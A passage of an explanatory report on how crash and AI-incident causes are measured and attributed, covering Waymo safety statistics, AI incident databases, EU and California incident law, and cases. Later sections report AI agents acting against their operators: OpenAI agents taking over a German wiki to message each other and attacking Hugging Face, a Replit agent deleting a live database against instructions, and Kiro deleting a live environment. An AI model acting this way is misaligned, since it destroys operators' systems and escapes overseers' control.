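| Leave out Waymo crashes that people wouldn't report | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
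| Keep only crashes with an injury or unknown severity | 0.42 | 1.71 | 75% lower |
| Treat empty Waymo cars as if they had been occupied | 0.58 | 1.71 | 66% lower |

The last row is a rough estimate. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the study's police-reportable crashes, 31 were empty. Six of the crashes with empty cars (19%) caused an injury or were of unknown severity, compared with 15 of the 33 with occupied cars (45%). If the share had also been 45% for empty cars, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. This assumes that empty and occupied cars have similar crashes, which may be wrong because a car on its way to a depot can drive on different roads and at different times than one carrying passengers. Even so, empty cars seem to explain only a modest part of Waymo's advantage.

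No row filters by fault, because both sides include crashes whoever caused them.

Some differences remain because nobody has the mileage data needed to adjust for them. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so slower streets might account for some of the lower injury rate. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If Waymo's cars drive more at night, when crash rates are generally higher, that would make its record look worse.

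Robotaxi mileage also includes empty driving to the next passenger, whereas a private car always has someone in it. If half of a fleet's miles were empty, its crash rate per mile with a passenger would be twice its rate per mile driven. These extra miles matter for judging whether robotaxi trips make the streets safer overall, but Waymo doesn't publish the split between miles with and without a passenger.

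### How much depends on the coders

The biggest correction in the table, from 7.4 to 1.28, depends on how three people read narratives that Waymo wrote. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that these readings are subjective. The narratives often lack detail, and the Cruise case and Jang's tests showed that an operator's wording can make a crash seem milder than it was.

The researchers checked their coding against whether the federal form recorded any police involvement. It did for 68% of the crashes they had coded "yes", 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes, which is reassuringly the order one would expect. But there were so many noes that 16% of them is about 92 crashes, more than the roughly 87 with police involvement among the yeses and maybes combined. The total is about 180, more than the 159 crashes the researchers counted as reportable, although they took the percentages as a sign that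 their count was, if anything, too high.

Police involvement doesn't prove that an officer filed a report, and people may be quicker to call the police about a robotaxi than about an ordinary car. It is still worth calculating how much the result would change if the coders had been too lenient. The two rows based on police involvement depend on the assumption that the shares for all companies also apply to Waymo's driverless cars.

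| Which of the 372 Waymo crashes count | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those coded "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe", as published | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Those with police involvement | About 83 | 1.66 | 59% lower |
| "Yes", "maybe", and any "no" with police involvement | About 113 | 2.26 | 44% lower |
| Enough to match the human rate | 203 | 4.06 | The same |
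| All of them | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the coders had wrongly rejected about 139 crashes, more than twice as many as they accepted. That is hard to believe, so the direction of the result seems reliable, even though the 68% figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

Other methods produce similar results. Jang's language model, which followed written rules, classified 26.8% of a comparable set of crashes as possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. If that difference applied equally to Waymo's cars, their rate would be 61% below the human rate. In an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo counted every crash for which the company had answered "yes" or "unknown" when asked whether police were investigating. They found a rate 55% lower than the human rate.

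### Who ran into whom

Teoh and colleagues also judged whether the automated vehicle was the primary contributor to each crash. Across all companies, including cars with a test driver, they thought it was, or might have been, in 23 of the 159 possibly police-reportable crashes (14%). For Waymo's driverless cars alone, the figure was ten of 64 (16%).

A share like this is hard to interpret as a measure of safety. Suppose other drivers started hitting Waymo's cars so often that its 64 crashes became 128, and the coders blamed the other drivers for all the extra crashes. Waymo's share would halve to 8%, although its passengers were in twice as many crashes. The share also can't be compared with one for human drivers, because nobody judged their crashes in the same way.

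Rates by role avoid both problems. The per-mile rear-end rates from IIHS, which earlier served to test the struck-car shortcut, are an example.

| Role in a rear-end crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Was hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |

Waymo's cars almost certainly run into others less often than human drivers do, since even the top of the interval is 63% below the human rate. The evidence that they are hit less often is weaker, since that interval includes 1. It still counts against Koopman's worry about odd braking, at least for Waymo's cars in those years. If the extra drivers in the example above had hit Waymo's cars from behind, the ratio would have been well above 1 instead of 0.60, and readers could have seen the problem that they would miss in the 16%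 share.

Some of the 13 crashes may have involved needless braking, but an analyst can calculate both ratios without determining whether they did. The analyst can also calculate the same ratios for human drivers from ordinary police records.

Splitting crashes by role and crash type leaves few in each group, which limits what the comparison can show. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes, and its uncertainty interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Companies must also report the slightest contact with a cyclist, which human drivers seldom do.

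### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo handles the same problem by adding unreported injury crashes to the human side, whereas IIHS removed minor crashes from the robotaxi's side. Waymo also adjusts the human baseline for location, so if its cars drive mostly in the busiest parts of a city, the human crash rates from those parts count for more. The method does not adjust for fault. Kusano and colleagues published it in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, and Waymo now updates the results on its website.

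Waymo (2025) said in its release notes that the website would focus on the most severe outcomes because they measure safety more directly. This focus also avoids most disputes over which minor collisions to count. The table gives the rates for the 271.3 million miles driven to June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
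| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The air bag row is probably the most trustworthy. Nobody has to interpret a narrative to tell whether an air bag deployed, and Waymo's air bags deploy even when the car is empty. Waymo also doesn't correct this row for unreported human crashes, so if some are missing, the true gap is wider. The reduction matches the one for injuries, which is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

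The 95% reduction is less secure because it comes from about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Two additional serious crashes would still leave a 91% reduction. Waymo takes the severity from police reports, and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

The injury row depends somewhat on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. Readers can easily apply the correction twice. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* suggested that robotaxis are probably even safer than the figures show, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo had already included that correction in its injury figures.

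Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was properly parked, to match police records, which don't count such vehicles either. The comparison is fair in this respect, but if a robotaxi makes another driver swerve into a pole, the comparison leaves out that crash, however badly the robotaxi drove.

### Where IIHS and Waymo agree

The two methods give almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81% for IIHS and 82% for Waymo, but the rates behind those percentages are very different.

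| Waymo's injury crashes | Human injury crashes | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (IIHS) | 1.49 (IIHS) | 81% lower |
| 0.67 (Waymo) | 3.77 (Waymo) | 82% lower |
| 0.67 (Waymo) | 1.49 (IIHS) | 55% lower |
| 0.28 (IIHS) | 3.77 (Waymo) | 93% lower |

IIHS counted fewer crashes than Waymo did, for both Waymo and human drivers. It excluded Waymo crashes with injuries so slight that people probably wouldn't have called the police, and compared the rest with police-recorded human crashes. Waymo counted every reported injury and raised the human figure to match. The periods and cities also differ somewhat. Combining one rate from each source could give anything from 55% to 93%, even with correct arithmetic.

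The human baselines differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's is 1.27. Adding unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure to only about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location, since Waymo's baseline gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's reduction in San Francisco is 90%, compared with 76% in the IIHS study. The IIHS baseline includes too many quiet places, but Waymo's depends on a more complicated adjustment that few readers could check, even with the data Waymo publishes.

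The agreement is reassuring because the two teams made different choices. But both used Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so their results aren't fully independent. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to account for the 68%, which seems very unlikely because regulators can demand to see the figure.

These results don't apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* compared early driverless crash rates in San Francisco with those of human ride-hail drivers, and found Waymo's rate below the human benchmark and Cruise's well above it. IIHS president David Harkey also limited his claim, saying in Carrier Management that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

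### The RAVE checklist

IIHS and Waymo researchers had already worked together on what a fair comparison requires. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out fifteen recommendations for such comparisons. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, "retrospective" because the studies use crashes that have already happened. The checklist grew out of a meeting in Washington in January 2024.

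| Aim | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Sound methods | Match crashes and mileage on both sides; be accurate, and where that isn't possible, err against the robotaxi; prefer outcomes that anyone can measure directly; adjust the data where raw counts mislead; state the uncertainty |
| Openness | Name every data source; describe the crashes and driving on each side; describe the fleet and where it operates; document each step; admit the limitations |
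| Careful interpretation | Build on earlier work and justify the scope; ask a specific question; draw only conclusions that the design supports; don't assume that results for minor crashes apply to severe ones; give crashes per mile, not miles per crash |

When unclear cases are counted against the robotaxi, a reader can treat the result as a minimum. IIHS did this by counting every "maybe" as reportable. The checklist also recommends repeating the analysis under different assumptions. In Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, for instance, 48% of its crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, so a small change in the threshold for counting a crash could remove nearly half of them.

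Crashes per mile is the better measure because miles per crash can hide large differences. Suppose one fleet drives 1 million miles per crash where human drivers average 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both fleets go 250,000 miles further between crashes, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and the second has 50% fewer. California's miles per disengagement had the same drawback.

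Seven of the checklist's 15 authors worked for companies developing automated vehicles. This doesn't seem to have weakened the advice on method, much of which makes it harder for a company to inflate its results. However, none of the 15 recommendations mentions fault. The requirement to match both sides would rule out filtering only the robotaxi's crashes by fault, but a company could follow the whole list and still publish an at-fault rate without saying who decided fault.

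### A table to ask for

A reader could ask any robotaxi company for a table like this one, which uses figures for Waymo. The rates are per million miles.

| Measure | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Who judged Waymo's crashes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Involvement:** crashes that people might report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | Three IIHS researchers | Teoh and colleagues |
| **Role:** ran into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | Three IIHS researchers | Teoh and colleagues |
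| **Role:** was hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | Three IIHS researchers | Teoh and colleagues |
| **Severity:** serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | Police | Waymo |
| **Severity:** air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | No judgement needed | Waymo |
| **Fault:** likely or possible primary contributor | 0.20 | Not available | Three IIHS researchers | Teoh and colleagues |

The company should also give the number of crashes behind each rate, the confidence interval, the dates and cities, and whether anyone was supervising the cars. For the fault row, it should say who assigned fault (its own staff, an insurer, a court or an outside researcher) and in how many cases fault was shared or undecided.

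The gap in the fault row would be fairly easy to fill. Researchers could take a few hundred police reports on human drivers from the same cities, remove anything that identifies the type of driver, mix them with the robotaxi reports, and have the same coders judge who contributed most to each crash.

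## How AI incident databases record causes

Researchers who study chatbots, hiring software or voice generators have no equivalent of the crash reports and mileage data available for robotaxis, so they rely mostly on public databases of AI incidents, which volunteers and editors compile from the news. Many of these databases include some information about causes, and people quote the totals. Figures from one tracker have appeared in the World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

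### From a news story to a record

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database, one of the largest, hoping that AI developers would learn from one another's failures as the aviation industry does. Anyone can submit a news report through a web form. An editor reviews it and groups it with other reports of the same event. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in March 2025, with between one and 58 reports each.

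The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm where "an AI system is implicated". A contributor needs only a plausible argument that harm occurred, so an event can be added without anyone establishing what the system did. The federal crash order is similarly broad, but NHTSA can demand data from a company. The database's editors usually know only what journalists found out.

Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, and nearly all the reports are in English. Individual contributors also affect the totals. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that the focus on police systems is partly due to a small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

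The database also doesn't record how often each system is used. Suppose it lists 40 incidents for one chatbot and 10 for another. If the first has handled 8 billion conversations and the second 1 billion, the first has half as many recorded incidents per conversation. Without those usage figures, a reader sees only that the first chatbot has four times as many incidents.

### Technical failures, known and suspected

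The database hosts several schemes for coding incidents because its founder assumed that reasonable people would classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of these schemes to every incident within the database, although MIT classifies them all in a separate tracker.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) scheme covers what the system was for, how it worked and what technical failure contributed to the harm. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a "known" failure as one that almost certainly contributed and a "potential" failure as one that probably did. Coders can attach the news report passage that supports a label and explain their reasoning, so others can check it.

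The most common known failure is "generalization failure" (68 incidents), in which a system performs poorly in situations unlike those it was trained on. The most common potential failure is a limited dataset (26 incidents), which isn't among the five most common known failures, presumably because outsiders rarely see the training data. An analyst who counted known and potential failures together could report up to 92 generalization failures instead of 68, and more than a quarter of them would be educated guesses.

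The failure fields in the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy cover only technical causes. If face-recognition software wrongly matches a man to a suspect and the police arrest him without checking his alibi, someone classifying the incident can record the false match in these fields but not the failure to check the alibi. Anyone who uses these fields to count causes will therefore tend to blame the system for harm that people could have prevented.

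### Harm linked to an AI system

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, starts with the harm when it classifies AI incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, an AI harm has four elements: someone or something that was harmed, the harm itself, an AI system, and a consequence of that system's behaviour to which the harm "can be directly linked". Two annotators classify each incident independently, and others review their work.

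This test is narrower than the database's own. Of the 28 incidents in transport and storage that annotators had coded, only 21 met CSET's definition. Some of the other seven may have been near misses, so the difference doesn't show how many were excluded because of the link to the AI system.

CSET also records how independently the system was operating. A higher number means less autonomy, roughly the reverse of SAE's levels for cars. At CSET's Level 1, no human oversees the system as it operates. At Level 2, a human watches the system and can override it, and at Level 3 the system only makes suggestions. The field is useful for judging fault because coders can record that a human was supervising without naming that person as the cause. It doesn't show whether the supervisor had a realistic chance to intervene.

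### Human or AI, intentional or not

MIT's causal taxonomy has three fields, called entity, intent and timing. The entity is whatever is "presented as the main cause", which can be a human, an AI system or something else. An outcome is intentional if it was expected from pursuing a goal. Timing records whether the problem arose before or after people began using the finished product. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives totals for 988 incidents.

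| Field | Most common | Next | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI: 699 (71%) | Human: 281 (28%) | 8 (1%) |
| Intent | Unintentional: 560 (57%) | Intentional: 416 (42%) | 12 (1%) |
| Timing | After deployment: 958 (97%) | Before deployment: 22 (2%) | 8 (1%) |

At least 127 of the intentional incidents must have "AI" as their cause, since only 289 incidents have any other cause. This can happen because the definitions overlap. "AI" covers a system that generates harmful content, while "human" covers improper use of a system, and a criminal using AI to make a fake video fits both. Two coders could therefore follow the instructions and still record different causes for the same scam.

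The "human" category is also broad enough to include a fraudster, a careless user and an engineer who chose poor training data. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents from another database, criticises such categories for not separating the algorithm, its developer and the organisation that adopted it. Many of the incidents it examined came from poor organisational decisions or failures to comply with the law, which a coder using MIT's fields could only record as "human".

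### One voice-cloning scam under each scheme

In one case in the database, a caller used a cloned voice to convince two Canadians that their son needed money for legal fees. Nobody identified the caller or the software. In a hypothetical version, reporters discover that the caller used a commercial service that is supposed to check whether speakers have agreed to have their voices cloned. The check accepted a clip of the son that the caller had copied from social media.

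| Scheme | Likely coding | Does the failed check appear? |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Known technical failure: "unsafe exposure or access" | Yes, if the coder treats it as a technical failure |
| CSET | Financial loss to the parents, directly linked to the cloned voice | No, but the system is still part of the record |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human, intentional, after deployment | No |

The MIT coding is reasonable, because the caller meant to steal the money and the police should know that. But suppose criminals use the service for 100 scams in a year, the company then fixes its check, and there are 20 scams the year after. All 120 would be coded as "human, intentional". As with the "driver error" label at the bend with the missing sign, a reader could not tell from the cause fields that the fix had prevented 80 scams, and might think that criminals had lost interest.

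*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 incidents and found that most arose from how people used the system but harmed someone other than the user. The company could have protected the parents in the example, who couldn't have protected themselves by using the software more carefully.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ban, effective from December 2026, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies to the product, although a database would probably record most incidents involving such images as intentional acts by humans.

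### A falling share with a rising count

MIT reports that the shares of incidents caused intentionally and incidents attributed to humans both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share attributed to "lack of capability or robustness", meaning the system didn't work reliably, fell over the same period. These trends alone don't establish that AI systems had become more reliable or that people were now the main problem.

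The shares can't support that conclusion, as an invented example shows.

| | First year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents from lack of capability or robustness | 60 | 90 | 50% more |
| All other incidents | 40 | 210 | 425% more |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 200% more |
| Share from lack of capability or robustness | 60% | 30% | Halved |

The share halves even though there are 30 more failures, because the number of other incidents has grown much faster. Something like this may have happened in the real data, since systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

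A rise from 60 to 90 failures doesn't show whether AI became more reliable, because the failure rate also depends on how often people used it. If people used AI 10 million times in the first year and 100 million times in the later one, failures fell from 6 to 0.9 per million uses, a drop of 85%. If use grew only to 12 million, failures rose to 7.5 per million, an increase of 25%. Other evidence shows that AI systems are more capable than they were in 2021.

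Reporting habits could also explain part of the trend. A chatbot inventing a fact was news in 2022 but rarely is now, while a scammer who poses as a film star and cheats a woman out of $850,000 still makes headlines. MIT warns that reporting is voluntary and that the trends in its data are only indicative.

### Eight language models and two experts

A language model assigns MIT's labels because there are too many reports for people to read. In June 2026, MIT published a pilot study of how well models do this. Two experts independently classified ten incidents, using the same raw reports and instructions as the models, then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. MIT compared the labels from eight models with these final labels. On cause, all eight models matched the final labels clearly more often than the two experts had agreed with each other before their discussion.

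That is encouraging, but the experts' agreement with each other is an easier standard than it sounds. Suppose two experts agree on 24 of the 30 cause labels (three for each incident), then discuss the other six and settle three in favour of each expert. Each expert then matches the final answers on 27 labels. A model that matches the final answers on 25 labels exceeds the experts' agreement of 24, but it makes five mistakes where each expert made three.

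A coder could also match 97% of the database's timing classifications by always answering "after deployment", so a high overall score on cause could hide low scores on entity or intent, which matter more for fault.

The models did much worse at assigning the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. MIT then rewrote the instructions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' agreement on every scheme. But MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them. It plans a larger study that will hold back some incidents for testing.

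MIT also plans to reclassify the whole database with a new model. If the new model labels some incidents "human" that the old one labeled "AI", the totals for each cause will change without any new incidents. Publishing both sets of labels for the older incidents would let readers see how much of any later trend comes from the change of model.

Two experts and eight models could all label the voice-cloning scam "human, intentional", but their agreement wouldn't make the categories useful. The same is true when coders agree because they follow the last-failure rule.

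### How companies respond

The database has fields for the developer, who made the system, and the deployer, who is responsible for it in use. These fields help keep companies in the record. Richards and colleagues found that both were known in 71.5% of incidents, and that they were the same organisation in almost 45%. Neither was known in 9.4%, and four-fifths of those cases involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio).

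Companies could supply the technical details that journalists lack. Since 2023, the editors have tagged reports that contain a company's response, and by March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues read these reports and found that only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. Most of the others recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or lawmakers, or quoted a company that a journalist or regulator had approached.

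The companies that did answer questions often blamed someone else. When software for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said customers could adapt it to their own practice. *Sports Illustrated*'s publisher, accused of running articles by invented authors, said it had licensed the articles from another company, which had promised that humans wrote them. Either explanation might be true, but a coder with only the news report can't check it. Even the five official statements lacked the technical detail that other developers would need to avoid the same mistakes.

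Richards and colleagues also found that incidents with a known culprit weren't more likely to get a response. Incidents with the same developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses, while those with neither known made up 9.4% and 29%. Most of the tagged responses came from people outside the companies, so these figures are weaker evidence about companies than they seem.

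Press coverage can also shift blame towards the product. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, one reporter noted that it was the third such crash with an emergency vehicle and asked why Tesla was allowed to sell an unfinished system.

### Failures with and without an attacker

An AI agent, which can run commands, send email or make purchases, may do harm because an attacker tricked it or because it made a mistake during ordinary work. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They gathered 602 candidate events from 17 kinds of source and merged the duplicates, leaving 487 records up to September 2026.

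| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A weakness that someone reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| A researcher's demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Failures without an attacker make up only 19% of the records but 47% of those with real harm. The latter figure is 42% when counting only generative AI systems that took the harmful action themselves. In one case, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. Security tests can easily miss such failures. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 test cases in a set called InjecAgent involved an attacker.

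Another field records whether the AI system acted, someone attacked it, or a person acted on its output. This is more informative than "human or AI" because it distinguishes people who follow bad advice from people who attack the system. The categories are still hard to tell apart, and the researchers marked 113 records as debatable.

The registry can't show how often agents fail. Real harm occurred in 38% of its records, but if researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, that share would drop to 31% without any agent behaving differently. One person made or settled the initial labels, and a second checked them while able to see the first person's answers, so there is no independent measure of agreement. The registry's researchers disclose a conflict of interest: their employer sells security products for agents. The registry excludes deepfakes, so the voice-cloning scam wouldn't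 appear in it.

### What the law treats as caused by AI

A database editor can include an event on a hunch, but a legal definition may require a company to report it. The OECD counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The word "use" extends the definition to harm caused by criminals using a system that works correctly. The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could have caused harm but didn't.

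The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase, "directly or indirectly", in its definition of a serious incident, but requires "an incident or malfunctioning" of the system and more severe harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses the but-for test for the causal link, but requires only that the harm would probably not have happened without the incident or malfunction. The link holds even if a human decision comes between the system's error and the harm. If a doctor gives the wrong treatment because an AI system misread a scan, the system's error still counts as an indirect cause.

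The but-for test has the same gap here as it did for the two stalled robotaxis. If the doctor had also read the scan independently and missed the tumour, the patient would have suffered the same harm without the software's mistake. The company could argue that it had nothing to report, even though the software would make the same mistake with a better doctor.

The draft also excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users", but includes those that result from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Suppose a diagnostic system makes 50 errors that lead to serious harm, and in 40 of them the doctor skipped a check that the manual required. A company that considers the skipped checks unexpected reports ten incidents, and one that considers them foreseeable reports 50. The company makes this judgement first, because under Article 73, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, it must report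 once it has established a causal link, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or sooner for deaths and the most serious disruptions.

Article 73's reporting duty covers only high-risk systems and will probably have little practical effect until the main rules for those systems apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page gave August 2026 as the article's starting date. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending law has since postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to August 2028 for other systems. The Commission doesn't appear to have published its final guidance.

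Even then, the duty won't cover many AI systems. The list of sensitive uses in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not voice, image or video generation as such. The draft guidance also excludes AI systems in cars, because cars have their own safety laws.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models and defines four kinds of incident. Two, theft of or tampering with a model and loss of control over it, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This counts even if no one is harmed. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York has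 adopted the same definition.

| Definition | Required link to the AI system | Must harm have occurred? | Does the voice-cloning scam count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | It is "implicated" | No | Yes |
| OECD | Its development, use or malfunction led to harm, even indirectly | Yes | Probably |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | An incident or malfunction led to serious harm, even indirectly | Yes | No, because the system isn't high-risk |
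| California's SB 53 | One of four listed events | Not for deception of the developer | No |

### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. They wrote roughly 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI treated the episode as misalignment (agents behaving in ways it didn't intend) rather than as a security incident.

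The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that OpenAI later sent the European Commission an incident report, but that the Commission wouldn't say when it had arrived. Under Article 55, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that this incident qualified, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious serious damage to property.

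By contrast, the OECD's monitoring service labels the event an incident in its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), because the agents had "directly led to harm". An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD says the entry doesn't represent its official views. The entry also combines the wiki event with the agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while The Next Web treats the two as separate events. The same behaviour could therefore add zero, one or two incidents to a total, depending on how a database defines incidents and groups events.

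OpenAI had some reason to report even if it wasn't obliged to. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Separating reporting from fault should make companies less inclined to argue that an incident doesn't count. Hennis also points out that the EU's voluntary code for these models, which OpenAI has signed, refers to near misses, although the Act doesn't. Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the episode.

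According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU. The two companies' numbers won't be comparable unless the Commission also tells them how to group events and whether to include near misses.

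## When a software agent's failure is recorded as user error

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage of its cost-tracking service for customers in one region of mainland China. An engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes to the live system. Amazon recorded the cause as "user error".

### Two accounts of the Kiro interruption

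The Financial Times reported the interruption in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report and Amazon's replies. In a separate published statement, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, "not AI".

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Was an AI tool involved? | Yes | Yes, but by coincidence |
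| What did Kiro do? | It chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours | The published statement doesn't mention a deletion |
| What were the permissions? | Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, who needed no second person's approval | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Was there a second outage? | Yes, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer | It is "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |

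The two accounts of the December event are compatible. Kiro could not have deleted the environment if the engineer's role had been narrower, and the broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a less destructive repair. Both caused the interruption by the but-for test, but Amazon named only the cause that involved a human, the engineer's broad role.

Under the last-failure rule, the human is usually at fault when a supervised car crashes, but Kiro would have been at fault in this case, because the deletion came after someone had set the permissions. Amazon reached "user error" by tracing the failure back to those permissions. A company that can choose its rule case by case can almost always avoid listing its product as the cause.

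Amazon has a commercial reason to call the failure user error, because it also offers Kiro to other companies. The engineer may therefore be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, though too little is public to be sure. AWS told CRN, in *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless the user changes that setting. Amazon hasn't said whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned off authorization requests. An engineer who read the request and approved it bears much more of the responsibility than one who never saw it.

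Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and trained its staff. The Decoder argues that these measures fit poorly with the claim that this was simply user error. They are weak evidence either way, because a second reviewer could catch a bad decision by an engineer or by an agent. But they suggest that the problem went beyond one person's mistake, since Amazon changed a rule for everyone. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't say who counts as a "peer" or whether the new rule covers access by agents.

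The number of incidents is also in dispute. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times of at least two outages, calling them "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon initially said the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", a narrower denial than its later statement. Someone counting outages involving Amazon's AI tools could record two or one, or none if they accept "not AI" as a reason for exclusion.

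### Whether people make the same mistake as often

Amazon mainly argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with a person making the change by hand. The permissions would have allowed it in either case. But an ordinary script with those permissions deletes an environment only if someone has written it to do so, whereas an agent selects the action itself. Giving an agent the same permissions therefore adds a new source of failure.

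An engineer might also decide to delete and rebuild a faulty system, so Amazon would need to compare the rates for agents and engineers to find out whether agents do this more often. In a hypothetical company, every outage involves a role with too many permissions.

| Who made the change | Changes | Outages | Outages per 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer, by hand | 200,000 | 10 | 0.5 |
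| An agent | 20,000 | 5 | 2.5 |

The company could truthfully say that people had caused twice as many outages as agents had, and in the same way. It could code all 15 as "user error: misconfigured access". But a change made by an agent would still be five times as likely to cause an outage as one made by an engineer. If the agents had caused the same five outages in 200,000 changes, their rate would be 0.25 per 10,000 changes, half the engineers' rate, and the company would have a good reason to use them more.

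Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but that means little without knowing whether and how anyone had looked. To compare error rates, the company would have to record which changes an agent made, including the successful ones. It would also have to compare similar work, because engineers may give agents the routine jobs and keep the risky ones for themselves, or give agents the tedious repairs that nobody understands.

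Counting only outages would also miss the mistakes that people caught, just as crash counts miss the times test drivers took over. If Kiro proposes to delete a live system and the engineer refuses, customers see no outage.

Amazon probably has many of these records. It says it reviews its operational failures internally, through a process called Correction of Error. According to The Stack, it publishes a full post-mortem for only about one incident a year, so outsiders can't calculate either rate.

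### Anthropic's change of mind

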